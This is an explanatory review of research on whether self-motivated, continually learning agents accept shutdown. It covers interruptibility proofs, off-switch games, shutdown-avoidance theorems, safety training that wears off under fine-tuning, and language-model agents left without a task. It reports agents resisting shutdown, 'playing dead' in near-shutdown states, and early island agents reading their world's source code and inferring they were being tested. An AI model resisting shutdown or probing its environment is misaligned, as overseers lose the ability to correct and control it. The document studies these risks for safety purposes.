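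Their remedy starts with what counts as an interruption. When the operator sends the signal, the robot temporarily follows a different policy, such as stopping or returning to the hall. To the learning algorithm, it looks as if the robot had chosen those actions itself. What it learns from them depends on the algorithm. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard methods, both estimate Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s. They move that estimate towards different targets:

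Q-learning: r + γ × (the highest Q available in the next state)

Sarsa: r + γ × (the Q of the action that the agent really takes next)

Suppose the robot gets a reward of 0.9 for each step in the hall, and 1 for moving to the study and for each further step there. With a discount factor of 0.5, staying in the hall is worth 1.8 and going to the study is worth 2. The owner then starts sending the robot back from the study at least half the time, with no reward for that step. This lowers the value of going to the study to less than 1.75. Sarsa includes the forced actions in its value estimates, so it learns to stay in the hall, where the owner doesn't interrupt it. Q-learning values the study by the best action available there, even when the owner has just forced a different one, so it still prefers the study.

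Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if, despite past interruptions, it eventually behaves as though it will never be interrupted again. They prove that Q-learning has this property and Sarsa doesn't, but that a small change to Sarsa's target gives it the property. They also prove a version of the result for an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic, computable environment.

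An early experiment in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) fits the theory. It used a small world with an off switch and a button that the agent should leave alone. Thornley and colleagues report that Rainbow, a program that builds on Q-learning, allowed shutdown, while A2C, which adjusts its policy directly, learned to resist it. Orseau and Armstrong had left open whether methods that search for a policy directly could easily be made safe.

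The proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa are better suited to temporary pauses than to emergency stops. They assume a finite world in which the agent can get from any state to any other, which rules out a switch that ends the run for good. The agent must also keep trying every action, so an interruption can't always take effect at first, though the probability that it does rises slowly towards 1.

The theory also assumes a correct reward function that interruptions don't affect, and intrinsic rewards can break that assumption. Suppose the owner stops a curious robot whenever it enters the study. As the robot's predictions improve everywhere else, the reward for other rooms falls from 0.5 to 0.05, but the study stays novel and its expected reward stays at 0.5. Q-learning ignores the interruptions, so the robot keeps going back. The interruptions have made the study the most attractive room in the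 flat, even though the robot isn't trying to avoid being stopped. The owner could fix this by letting the robot explore the study under supervision until it had nothing left to learn there.

When the reward is empowerment, interruptions can affect learning through the reward itself. If the robot's records pair the action it chose with the blank that followed, its estimated empowerment falls to 1.5 bits, and even Q-learning will then favour places where nobody interrupts the robot. Recording the forced action instead of the chosen one would avoid the problem, because the link between actions and results would stay intact. Deleting the interrupted steps is less safe because, as Orseau and Armstrong warn, it is likely to introduce a bias of its own.

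### Why an agent might defer

Safe interruptibility makes an agent disregard interruptions. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) looked for a reason an agent might welcome them. In their game, a robot can act immediately and bypass the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it is unsure what that is.

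Suppose the robot thinks its plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting for the human to decide is worth 6 on average if the human knows which case it is and chooses well, because the human then switches the robot off exactly when the plan would do harm. The human's decision is useful information, so the robot has a reason to keep the off switch working.

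The robot has less reason to wait for the human as the human becomes less reliable. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, and once e passes 40% the robot does better to bypass the human. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the results to any beliefs and any pattern of human error. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer its passenger an off switch. They also concede that the switch is the robot's only source of information in the game. If the robot had other sources, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed from them, and then decide for itself.

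A robot that is unsure what people want can have a reason to let them switch it off, but little of that reason remains without external reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a robot that treats the human as an ordinary part of its environment, who presses the off switch with some fixed probability regardless of the plan's value. If the robot waits for the human, chance decides whether it acts or is switched off, so waiting can't have a higher expected value than the better of those two outcomes. An agent driven by empowerment, curiosity or internal balance is in much the same position. It may be very unsure about the world, but learning what people want wouldn't change what its formula rewards. A curious robot might be rewarded for learning when its owner presses the switch, and might even provoke a few presses to find out, but it would have no reason to treat a press as a sign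 that it should stop.

According to Thorstad, a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley shows that, under six assumptions, an agent will reliably prevent its shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen when the button stays unpressed. Thorstad replies that people usually ask an agent to shut down before they press the button, and that the request changes the situation. His dog, for example, would rather keep something disgusting in its mouth but drops it when told to. He argues that an urgent request to shut down is evidence that continuing may be disastrous, and that an agent that cares about human preferences would give the request weight.

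Thorstad therefore says that anyone who uses the theorem to predict a catastrophe must also defend the assumption that the agent is badly confused about human preferences or largely unconcerned with them. That demand is fair for AI systems in general, but the agents discussed here are unconcerned by design, because their formulas contain no term for what people want. Even so, the theorem doesn't show how much harm the agent could do, or whether its training has produced an agent that really maximises the formula.

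### Goals that training leaves open

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) examines how a trained agent will respond to shutdown in a situation unlike any it has met. Training rarely narrows an agent's possible goals to one. In the video game CoinRun, for example, if the coin is always at the far end of the level during training, getting the coin and reaching the far end fit the training equally well. An agent trained this way may learn to reach the far end, and then run past a coin placed elsewhere.

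Suppose the robot is in an unfamiliar building and can either shut down or explore. One goal that fits its training gives a one-time reward of 20 for shutting down and a reward of 1 for each step spent in a particular new room. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying in the room forever is worth 10, so the robot shuts down. If the two rewards are swapped, as in the symmetry argument of Turner and colleagues, the room is worth 200 and shutting down is worth 1, so the robot stays on. The swapped goal fits the training just as well, because neither state occurred in training. If there are n places that the robot can keep returning to, every goal that favours shutdown has n such counterparts. At least n/(n + 1) of the possible goals therefore lead the robot to avoid shutdown, which is 90% when there are nine such places.

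Krakovna and Kramar list six simplifying assumptions:

- The agent learns a goal during training.
- That goal is a random choice from all those that fit the training.
- The numbers of states and actions are finite.
- No reward is negative.
- The discount factor is high.
- The agent can't get from the new situation back to any state it saw in training.

The random choice is the weakest of these, and Thorstad objects to it much as he objects to rearranging rewards. Someone who has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino one, and trained systems also apply what they have learned about general features, such as theft, to new cases. The result shows that training data alone doesn't rule out shutdown avoidance, but not how likely a real agent is to avoid shutdown.

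The proof applies only partly to self-motivated agents. It requires rewards that are never negative, which holds for prediction error and empowerment but not always for homeostatic rewards. A robot with one continuous life can usually walk back to familiar rooms, which violates the last assumption. A continual learner also doesn't keep a randomly chosen goal in the new building, because its reward formula still scores it there and training continues. The argument therefore applies mostly to the learner's first few choices, though one of those might be to disable the switch.

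### The missing experiment

None of the experiments described so far tested whether an agent driven only by curiosity, empowerment or homeostasis would disable an off switch that a person could press. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) cites the curious game-playing agents of Burda and colleagues as experimental support for the worry that AI systems may resist shutdown. These agents are the closest case, but they had no off switch, so their behaviour is evidence only about avoiding the end of a game.

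Altman's grids contained a shutdown trap, but he built those agents either to value survival itself or to need it for another goal. In the *AI Safety Gridworlds* test, the agents that allowed or resisted shutdown were learning from a task reward. The case for expecting self-motivated agents to protect their drives from being rewritten rests on idealised models. The empowerment formula implies that an agent would disable its off switch if its horizon is long enough and its model includes the switch, but nobody has yet tested this, even on a small scale.

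### A goal of being shut down

Conitzer proposes making shutdown the agent's main goal and useful work a secondary one, which the agent pursues only if it can't shut itself down. A weak system can't, so it does the work, but a dangerously capable one shuts itself down before it does anything else.

To make this happen at the right moment, Conitzer proposes two sandboxes (sealed computing environments), one inside the other. A simple, reliable off button sits between the inner and outer walls. Developers make the outer wall as strong as they can and the inner wall deliberately weak, so that any worrying ability is enough to open it. For instance, if they fear the system might gain free access to the internet, they set up a public web page that opens the inner sandbox as soon as anyone visits it, and tell the system about the page.

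Conitzer shows that no dangerous system would ever be built if four assumptions hold:

1. For every dangerous level of ability, some lower level is enough to escape the inner sandbox.
2. Developers test a system between those two levels before they try a stronger one.
3. That system escapes and presses the button immediately.
4. The developers then stop building stronger systems.

He presents these as strong assumptions, to show how hard it is to make the idea foolproof. Developers might respond to each shutdown by thickening the inner wall. The system might find a destructive way to shut itself down, or launch other AI systems first to make sure it stayed off. People might also come to depend on a system that eventually reached the button.

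An advantage of applying the proposal to self-motivated agents is that a designer could add a single bonus for pressing the button and, for an empowerment agent, calculate how large it must be. With four moves and a three-step horizon, empowerment can't exceed 6 bits. At a discount factor of 0.9, the rest of the run is worth at most 60, so a bonus above 60 makes pressing the button now better than carrying on or pressing it later. Prediction error has no upper limit unless the designer sets one.

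Continual learning weakens the second assumption, which relies on developers testing one system before they build a stronger one. An agent that learns throughout its life can become the stronger system while it is in use. Conitzer recommends tests that a system passes either right away or never, so that it doesn't shut down unexpectedly after years of service. Such tests are hard to design for a system that keeps gaining abilities.

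### Training for indifference to run length

Thornley takes a different approach, which is to train agents to have preferences between runs of the same length but not between runs of different lengths. Thornley and colleagues say an agent has a preference if it makes the same choice every time, and lacks one if it chooses at random.

They train agents on small grids with coins to collect and a button that delays the end of the run. Each agent plays the same grid many times without being able to tell one run from another, and each coin's reward is multiplied by

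λ^(N − (i − 1)/k)

where λ is 0.9, N is how often the agent has already chosen this length, i is the number of the current run and k is the number of possible lengths. Suppose there are two lengths and the agent chose the long one in its first four runs. In the fifth, the multiplier is 0.81 for another long run and 1.23 for a short one. The agent can't alternate on purpose, because it doesn't know which run it is in. Its best policy is to choose each length half the time and then collect as much as it can.

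Thornley and colleagues measured indifference as the entropy of the agent's choice of length, which is at most 1 bit for two lengths. Agents trained this way scored 0.995, while agents trained on the coins alone scored 0.199 and almost always pressed the delay button. Within their chosen length, the first group collected 90% of the available coin value and the second collected 94%.

An agent that chooses at random whether to delay shutdown may still be safe if it won't sacrifice anything to delay it. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proves that, given some further conditions, an agent with no preference about how long it runs before shutdown won't sacrifice anything to make one length of time more likely than another. If resisting shutdown always requires giving up something, such as time or effort, the agent won't resist. Thornley and colleagues call the argument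 plausible but still somewhat speculative.

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended the training to neural networks and language models. On unfamiliar grids, the networks collected 11% or 18% more of the coins available for their chosen length than ordinary agents did, depending on the algorithm. A June 2026 post with the same title adds a test of whether two small language models would give up points to influence their shutdown. In one prompt, the model is drafting a speech. It has a 60% chance of being shut down early, with a score of 4, and a 40% chance of being shut down late, with a score of 9. It can cut the chance of an early shutdown to 30%, but then loses a point either way. This trade raises the average score from 6.0 to 6.5, so a model that aimed only to maximize its average score would accept it.

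| Model | Average probability of paying, before and after | Prompts where paying was the likelier choice, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 62% → 30% | 59% → 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 42% → 23% | 53% → 0% |

This result is encouraging because the models had trained only on choices whose outcomes were certain and had to extend what they learned to gambles. But they were answering multiple-choice questions about shutdown, which is quite different from acting to prevent it, and a 30% chance of paying is far from a guarantee.

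Thorstad's main objection is that an agent indifferent to run length will give up a long run half the time, however much good it could do with the extra steps. Where a longer run is better for everyone, the loss can be arbitrarily large. The reported gains of 11% and 18% don't rebut this objection, because they count coins only relative to the length the agent chose.

The multiplier works with any reward, so in principle a designer could apply it to an intrinsic one. But curiosity is a poor fit, because a forward model that remembers earlier runs makes each repeat less rewarding than the last. The method also needs many runs that the agent can't tell apart, while a robot that operates continuously remembers its past and is never reset. Developers could first train the robot in repeated simulations and switch on the drive later, but the indifference would then have to persist through all its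 later learning.

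## How behaviour changes when learning never stops

If developers train an agent to accept shutdown, a test can confirm only that it does so at the time of the test. A continual learner keeps changing afterwards, and its behaviour can change a great deal even if nobody edits its reward formula.

### Sources of drift

A curiosity reward fades wherever the agent has learned what there is to learn, so the agent moves on. Suppose a curious robot earns 0.5 for opening a kitchen drawer, 1% less each time after that, and could earn 0.2 for opening the medicine cabinet. If it always picks the higher reward, it opens the drawer 92 times and then opens the cabinet. A tester who watched only the first 90 choices would have reported that the robot leaves medicines alone. The robot hasn't malfunctioned, and its reward formula hasn't changed.

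The behaviour of an agent rewarded for empowerment drifts because the agent keeps gaining skills. A robot that learns to work door handles has more futures to choose between, and new skills can also raise its empowerment above a limit that its designer relied on. With four moves and a three-step horizon, empowerment can't exceed 6 bits, so a bonus just above 60 was enough to make such an agent press its own off button. Belikov suggests letting agents choose among learned skills, each lasting many moves, and using empowerment to train how they choose. If the robot added 28 skills to its four moves, the ceiling over three choices would rise to 3 × log₂ 32 = 15 bits, and the bonus would have to exceed 150. Three choices would also reach much further into the future than three moves.

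Control can also accumulate from one environment to the next. Dai, Gopnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Is Worth Representing?*, apply empowerment to an agent's own concepts, so that a concept is worth keeping if it widens the range of models the agent can build. Their system stores useful concepts in a library and reuses them on new tasks. When they removed the empowerment score, the system lost its advantage on those tasks. The experimenters supplied the goals and didn't study safety, so this is only indirect evidence about a robot that chooses what to control.

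New learning can also overwrite old learning, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A neural network stores many behaviours in the same weights, so an update that improves one can damage another. If developers trained a robot to stay out of the bathroom and then left it to learn from its drive alone, nothing would refresh that lesson. If the bathroom also offered intrinsic reward, each visit would teach the robot to go back.

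Finally, the agent's actions determine the data it learns from. A robot that stops visiting a room gets no more evidence about it, so a mistaken belief about that room can last for years. Small chance events may then lead two identical robots to behave quite differently. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) propose measuring this by running a system for a while, copying it, continuing the copies with different random numbers, and seeing how far they diverge. If the copies of a curious robot soon had little in common, testing one would be a poor guide to how the others would behave, or to its own future behaviour.

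### An agent that must try everything

Some things are too dangerous to learn by trying. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that a demanding kind of learner can't leave them alone. They study agents that are asymptotically optimal. In any computable environment, the value of such an agent's policy approaches the best value possible from the position it has reached:

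V\*(history so far) − V(history so far) → 0

The theorem states that, for an agent meeting this requirement, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible with probability 1. Inaccessible means that, from some time on, the agent no longer gets recognisable opportunities to bring the event about with even a small fixed probability. The result holds even though the requirement sounds modest, since an agent that has fallen into a trap only has to do as well as anything could from inside it.

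If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because in the real world almost any capable agent has the means to destroy itself. The term is slightly misleading, since the definition would also cover a robot that had become indestructible. The proof also applies to other events. For example, a robot controlled by such an agent will eventually start a fire in the flat unless it loses the ability to.

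The theorem assumes that no course of action in the true environment leads to nearly maximal reward forever, an assumption called No Heaven.

1. Suppose a robot pushes a spoon into a wall socket three times, gains nothing, and never does it again, although it keeps having the chance.
2. There is a computable environment that matches the real one so far, but in which a fourth attempt brings maximal reward forever.
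3. The robot never makes the fourth attempt, so it has the same experiences in both environments and behaves the same way in both. By the No Heaven assumption, its reward stays below the maximum. In the imagined environment it therefore keeps missing something better, and is not optimal there.
4. An asymptotically optimal agent has to become optimal in that environment too, so it must try a fourth time, and by the same reasoning a fifth, without end.

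If each attempt has a 1% chance of destroying the robot, the robot has a 37% chance of surviving 100 attempts and less than a 1% chance of surviving 500. As a child, one of the three researchers wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely, but it bothered him that he could never settle the question, whereas an asymptotically optimal agent would have to settle it.

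The idealised agent AIXI isn't asymptotically optimal and may decide that further exploration is not worth the risk. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified agent that can always take a reward of 0.5, or try another action that gives 0 but might start giving 1 at some unknown time. At the start, one try raises the expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. After a failed try at step 100, the agent is 99% sure that the other action will never give a reward, and another try is worth at most 0.455. The agent therefore stops trying and may miss the higher reward, which seems a sensible trade-off for staying intact.

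Their own agent, Mentee, leaves exploration to a mentor, who could be a person. At each step, Mentee estimates how much it would learn, about the world and about the mentor's habits, if the mentor took over for a while. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to hand over control. Otherwise, it takes the actions it expects to bring the most reward. Mentee starts with finite uncertainty, so it has only a finite amount to learn, and the probability of handing over control falls to zero. Cohen and colleagues prove that its performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's.

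Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee on a ten-by-ten grid with hidden traps that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee did better on average than its mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor in about 7% of steps. The protection covers only exploration, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, so Mentee could still generalise badly and walk into a trap while pursuing reward on its own.

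All of this concerns agents with an external reward. Whether the proof carries over to an intrinsic reward depends on whether one more attempt could ever lead to maximal reward forever.

- For information gain it could not, because an agent with finite uncertainty eventually runs out of things to learn.
- If the reward is the negative of the drive, a homeostatic robot with a reliable charger may already be in "heaven", and has no need to try the socket.
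- An empowerment agent is more exposed. The next attempt might always be the one that opens up many more options for good.

Cohen and colleagues don't consider these cases, and ordinary learning programs aren't guaranteed to be optimal in every computable environment. But an agent that the theorem doesn't cover can still destroy itself. Two of the three agents that fell into the traps, BayesExp and Inq, explore by seeking information, much as a curious agent does.

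A mentor would suit a homeostatic robot, which could leave the exploring to its owner and otherwise keep itself charged. But a mentor is a poor fit for a purely curious agent, which only explores and would have nothing to do if the mentor took that over.

### When the surroundings change a little

Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, prove that in two cases an agent that accepts shutdown will still do so after a small change in its environment. They count an agent as safe if it reaches one of a set of shutdown states, which it can't leave.

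The first case covers agents that are close to optimal for a known reward. Suppose every policy within 0.2 of the best value shuts down within 10 steps on average. Then in any sufficiently similar environment, every policy within 0.1 of the best shuts down within 11 steps. Two environments are similar if their states can be matched so that the same actions bring similar rewards and lead to similar states. The result still holds if the agent changes its policy as it learns, as long as the policy stays close to optimal.

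The guarantee fails if the new environment contains a state that is almost a shutdown state. Gunter and colleagues call this "playing dead". For example, a robot might have a standby mode that looks like being off, except that it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of waking up at each step. The rewards and transitions are nearly the same as for real shutdown, so the environment has hardly changed by the researchers' measure. Yet every near-optimal policy may now choose standby and never shut down. Digital organisms in evolution experiments have behaved similarly.

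The second case is a policy that stays fixed while its inputs shift slightly, such as a language model that receives rephrased requests. Here the probability of eventually shutting down can fall by no more than the size of the change multiplied by

B = (1 / (1 − λ)) × (1 + 1 / (1 − λ)) × number of shutdown states

as long as the change is small enough. The number λ measures how slowly the agent gets to shutdown. If it has a 10% chance of shutting down at each step, λ is 0.9 and, with one shutdown state, B is 110. A change of size 0.0001 then lowers the probability of shutdown by at most 1.1 percentage points. If the chance is only 1% per step, B is 10,100 and the same change could remove all the safety there was.

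These results apply less to self-motivated agents than their subject suggests. The first case starts from an environment where the best policies shut down. The best policies for prediction error and empowerment usually keep running, so for the first case to apply, a designer would have to add something like Conitzer's bonus for pressing the off button.

The second case needs a fixed policy, which a continual learner doesn't have. Gunter and colleagues suggest counting the agent's memory as part of the state, so that the rule linking memory and surroundings to actions stays the same. That is mathematically sound, but every adjustable 16-bit number in the agent's memory multiplies the number of states by 65,536. A tester would also have to know how the agent behaves with each memory it might come to have, and drift makes that hard to find out.

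Gunter and colleagues acknowledge other limits. The changes their theorems allow may be too small to matter in practice, and an agent that eventually shuts down may have resisted first. Their definition of safety is also easy to satisfy in a useless way. A 1 in 1,000 chance of shutdown at every step would make any agent "safe" within 1,000 steps on average, whatever it did before then.

### Safety training that wears off

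The best experimental evidence of drift comes from language models. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, and customers often train them further for their own purposes. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 examine how this further training affects the refusals. The models in these studies learned from data that people supplied, and none had an intrinsic drive.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on three harmless tasks in a row, trying all six possible orders. The tasks were completing code, summarising German news and answering science questions. After each task, they sent the model 240 harmful requests and counted how often it complied. By the end, the harmless training had made both models comply more often, by an amount that depended on the order of the tasks and especially on which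 came last.

They then compared two ways of preventing this, both of which mix 500 stored examples into the 5,000 for each task. Of the stored examples, 350 are harmful requests with refusals and 150 are harmless requests with helpful answers. The training minimises

task error + β × error on the stored answers + α × distance from the original model's outputs

The model trains on the stored answers when β is 1 and α is 0. When β is 0 and α is 1, it is trained only to match the original model's responses to the stored requests. The table shows the change in Mistral's behaviour from the original model, in percentage points, averaged over three task orders.

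| Method | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Practising the stored answers | −51.1 | +53.4 |
| Matching the original model | −5.4 | +5.1 |

The harmless requests in the table sound dangerous, which makes them a hard test, but even so, practising refusals made the model far too cautious. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) likewise reports that too many safety examples lead a model to reject harmless questions. The drop of 51.1 points also shows that the original Mistral complied with more than half of the harmful requests. Practising refusals therefore taught the model to refuse requests that the original would have answered, while training it to match the original mostly preserved the refusals it already made. Using both methods together reduced the excessive refusals and left performance on the three tasks about the same.

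*Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) compared six continual-learning methods on three model families and three tasks. All six led to fewer harmful answers than ordinary further training, even when the customer's data contained harmful examples. The best was Dark Experience Replay, which matches the original model's outputs on stored examples, as in the second row of the table.

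Another of the six shows how forgetting happens. A network learns by moving its weights a small step against the gradient, the direction in which its error rises fastest. Suppose a network has only two weights. The error on old safety examples has gradient (1, 0), and the error on the new task has gradient (−1, 1). With a step size of 0.1, learning the new task changes the weights by (0.1, −0.1), which raises the safety error by about 0.1. The method removes the part of the new gradient that conflicts with the old one:

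new gradient − [ (new · safety) / (safety · safety) ] × safety = (−1, 1) + (1, 0) = (0, 1)

The step is now (0, −0.1). The network still learns the task, and to a first approximation the safety error doesn't change. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a similar projection for the opposite purpose, to stop safety training from damaging a model's general abilities. They point out that it protects only when steps are small and only on the chosen reference examples, so it can't guarantee that nothing else is lost.

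Earlier work had found that refusals depend largely on one direction in a model's internal activity, so Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tracked that direction to check for forgetting. In Mistral, practising the stored answers shifted it more than matching the original model did, yet the model answered fewer harmful requests. In Llama, most refusals after such practice survived even when the researchers removed the direction. An operator who monitored only this direction could therefore raise a false alarm or miss a real problem.

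How much of this applies to a self-motivated robot depends on where its restraint is stored. Further learning can't erase a drive written as a formula outside the network's weights, but it can erase restraint that developers trained into the weights, such as Thornley's indifference to run length. The robot may even be more likely to lose its restraint than the language models, which got no reward for complying with harmful requests. If restraint reduces the robot's intrinsic reward, learning constantly tends to weaken that restraint, and a few stored examples may not be enough to preserve it.

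### Do open-ended systems need their own safety research?

Open-ended AI keeps producing new things without a fixed target, as biological evolution does. Some researchers who work on it think it needs a separate branch of safety research. Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish what the designer hopes for, what the system rewards, and what the resulting agents come to want. For example, evolution rewards survival and reproduction, but people want food, and in rich countries more of them die from obesity or drug addiction than from starvation. The designer of an open-ended system, like someone who regulates an economy, sets incentives and waits to see what results.

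Ecoffet and colleagues see a tension between creativity and control, and they acknowledge that little is known about how to resolve it. Breeders made foxes tame in only 30 generations, which suggests that people can reshape what an open-ended process such as evolution has already produced. But the cane toads released in Australia to control a pest did great ecological damage and left the pest unharmed. Ecoffet and colleagues offer few confident recommendations. One benchmark they suggest would require a system to discover as many new behaviours as possible without ever trying one that crashes into a wall.

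In *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems*, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) define an open-ended system as one whose products are both novel and learnable. Products are novel if an observer who stops learning will always meet later ones that are harder to predict, and learnable if an observer who has seen more of them predicts later ones better. They argue that earlier tests and guarantees go out of date because the system's goals can also change during its life. They want oversight that adapts for as long as the system runs, along with limits on how far it may explore at once and how complex its products may become. In their view, nobody can have safety, speed and novelty all at once.

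The point about outdated tests is right, and it applies to any agent that keeps learning. The argument from unpredictability is weaker, because unpredictability follows from the definition and doesn't imply harm. For example, a program that drew stranger and stranger pictures forever would meet the definition. Sheth and colleagues also mention the objection that present systems aren't capable enough to do much damage, so safety work could wait.

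A more specific reply is that agents with intrinsic objectives rarely get that far because they stall. Belikov doesn't discuss safety, but the failures he lists support this view. He describes agents that stall by staring at noise, by settling beside a switch with many settings, and in several less obvious ways.

- One method rewards an agent for developing skills that a second network can tell apart. An agent in the middle of a circle can satisfy it by taking a small step in a different direction for each skill, without ever leaving the centre.
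- If a program rescales its novelty scores within each batch of experience, it keeps ranking some runs as more novel than others, even while all of them are becoming more alike.
- An agent that edits images for a mixture of intrinsic rewards may find a limited set of patterns that score well and cycle through them indefinitely.

Belikov concludes that an agent can exhaust a fixed intrinsic objective or find a trick that satisfies it, and that lasting novelty also requires a supply of new challenges. This fits the experiments so far, including the one with the empowerment agent that went back and forth between the middle of a room and its food. Today's agents are more likely to stall than to steadily develop dangerous abilities.

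Stalling is an unreliable safeguard, though. It makes an agent useless, so engineers are trying to prevent it. Belikov's remedies are scarce energy, rival agents and a mixture of drives. An agent playing with a switch has no reason to compete for resources, but scarcity and rivals would give it one. A stall can also end without engineers' help. A curious robot that has learned everything in its flat will start exploring again when its owner buys a new appliance or moves house, perhaps years after anyone last tested it.

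## What language-model agents do when given no task

Researchers have not yet run a capable agent for weeks on intrinsic reward alone, so people discussing what one might do often turn to language-model agents. These are programs that repeatedly call a language model and carry out the actions it writes. Several groups have left such agents running without a task, or in simulated worlds where they could die. Others have measured how often the agents interfere with attempts to shut them down.

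All of this evidence is indirect. The language model's weights usually stay fixed while the agent runs, so the agent changes only through its memory, which is mostly text that it writes and later reads back. It also computes no intrinsic reward, such as one for finding something new or gaining control. Its apparent drives come from earlier training, first on human text, in which people get bored, explore and fear death, and then with external rewards, such as those based on people's ratings or on solving problems correctly.

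Researchers have to infer a language model's motives, if it has any, from how it behaves under different instructions, because there is no reward formula from which to calculate them.

### Thirteen agents on an island

The most detailed study of agents without a task is *Is this machine playing?*, from MIT (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026). The researchers put 13 agents, called Eko, on separate copies of a simulated island for 30 hours each. Every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.7 inside an ordinary coding assistant. The island had hills, a tall column called the Spire, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Each agent received the position of every object as text and could walk, jump, and pick up, place or throw things. It kept one file of past events and another of knowledge and techniques. Every hour the researchers reset the island and cleared the model's working context, so only the files carried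 over.

The agents were given some direction, though no goal. One file described each agent as a curious character that got bored easily and loved exploring. Whenever an agent stopped, the software prompted it to carry on doing whatever it wanted. Cloos and colleagues also ran five agents without the character description and with a much shorter prompt, and saw no clear difference in the range of activities, so the description was probably not the main cause of the behaviour.

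The prompting and the hourly resets may have mattered more. Cloos and colleagues found that without the resets, an agent became less active after a few hours and often fell into idle loops. A working curiosity reward would keep an agent exploring as long as it had something left to learn, without anyone telling it to continue.

On the island, the agents invented their own challenges. One built a monument, surrounded it with eight cubes, and tried to hop all the way round without touching the ground. Another drew a different figure with the cubes in each of 25 consecutive hours, including an anchor, a butterfly and a sailboat. A third used the ring as a basketball hoop and set up cubes as bowling pins. One agent checked its record of 50 juggling catches, found that the cube had never really left its hands, cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules.

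Five agents on GPT-5.5 and five on Kimi K2.6 had the same instructions but took up far fewer activities. The GPT-5.5 agents also spent more of their time editing their files or resting. The agents' curiosity therefore seems to depend heavily on the model, and so on how its developer trained it.

Cloos and colleagues tested whether the agents had learned anything by giving them four one-hour tasks and comparing them with 13 identical agents that had never seen the island.

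| Task | After 30 hours on the island | New to the island |
|---|---|---|
| Build as many five-block towers as possible | 8 of 13 built more than two | 2 of 13 built more than two |
| Put objects on top of the Spire | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
| Throw a block onto the Spire without climbing | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest single tower | About the same | About the same |

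Because the weights never changed, any advantage had to come from the files, and the researchers confirmed this by editing them. The island starts with enough cubes for only two five-block towers, but throwing the rock hard enough creates more. When the researchers deleted every mention of this trick from one agent's files, its average fell from six towers to two, but its scores on the other tasks did not change. Six agents had also discovered that a block flies much higher when thrown mid-jump, which the researchers did not know their simulator allowed. Without its notes on this technique, one agent took 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds to get a block onto the Spire.

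The files also preserved mistakes. One agent recorded as "verified" that jumping was useless for climbing, and advised itself not to waste time trying. It never got onto a raised platform in 30 hours, although other agents did so repeatedly. Another believed that it had to build towers by throwing blocks, and built taller ones after the researchers deleted that belief. The agents' behaviour drifted without any change in their weights. A false belief about what an operator permits could persist in the same way, although people can read a text file and correct it.

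The riskiest behaviour came from early runs, before the researchers had isolated the agents from the rest of the computer. Some agents read the source code of their world. Some came across other runs of the experiment and began interacting with them. Others worked out from the names of nearby folders that they were in an experiment, and wrote notes about what it might be testing. Cloos and colleagues don't say how often any of this happened. They solved the problem by containing the agents, and they recommend extra monitoring and purpose-built "playgrounds" for agents with this much freedom.

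The later runs provide little evidence about safety because nothing on the island could be harmed. An agent that walked off the edge reappeared at its starting point. The hourly reset was a kind of shutdown, but an agent inside the sealed environment had no obvious way to delay it.

*Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, quotes Norelli as saying that the field lacks a machine that can learn without an outside intelligence providing demonstrations or rewards. The model received neither during its 30 hours on the island, but its earlier training had supplied both. According to Begeek's *Des agents IA découvrent seuls des stratégies* (2026), the cognitive scientist Eunice Yiu was impressed by the agents but wanted more evidence about the cognition behind their behaviour.

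### Agents with only a memory and a prompt

Szeider's 2025 paper *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* removed the island as well. In 18 runs with six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google, each agent had a lasting memory and received its own output as input. The agents settled into three patterns. Some produced projects over many cycles, some ran experiments on their own thinking, and some wrote about their own nature. Certain models followed the same pattern in every run. This is only a rough indication of a stable habit, since each model had three runs on average, but it fits the differences between models on the island.

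A less formal example comes from AI Village, a project in which several agents share a chat and have their own computers. In a week without a set goal, AI Digest reports, Claude Opus 4 played the number puzzle 2048, Claude Opus 4.1 worked through Sudoku puzzles, o3 searched for a missing spreadsheet, and Gemini 2.5 Pro began documenting faults in the platform. (A language model wrote this summary, which carries a warning that it may contain errors.)

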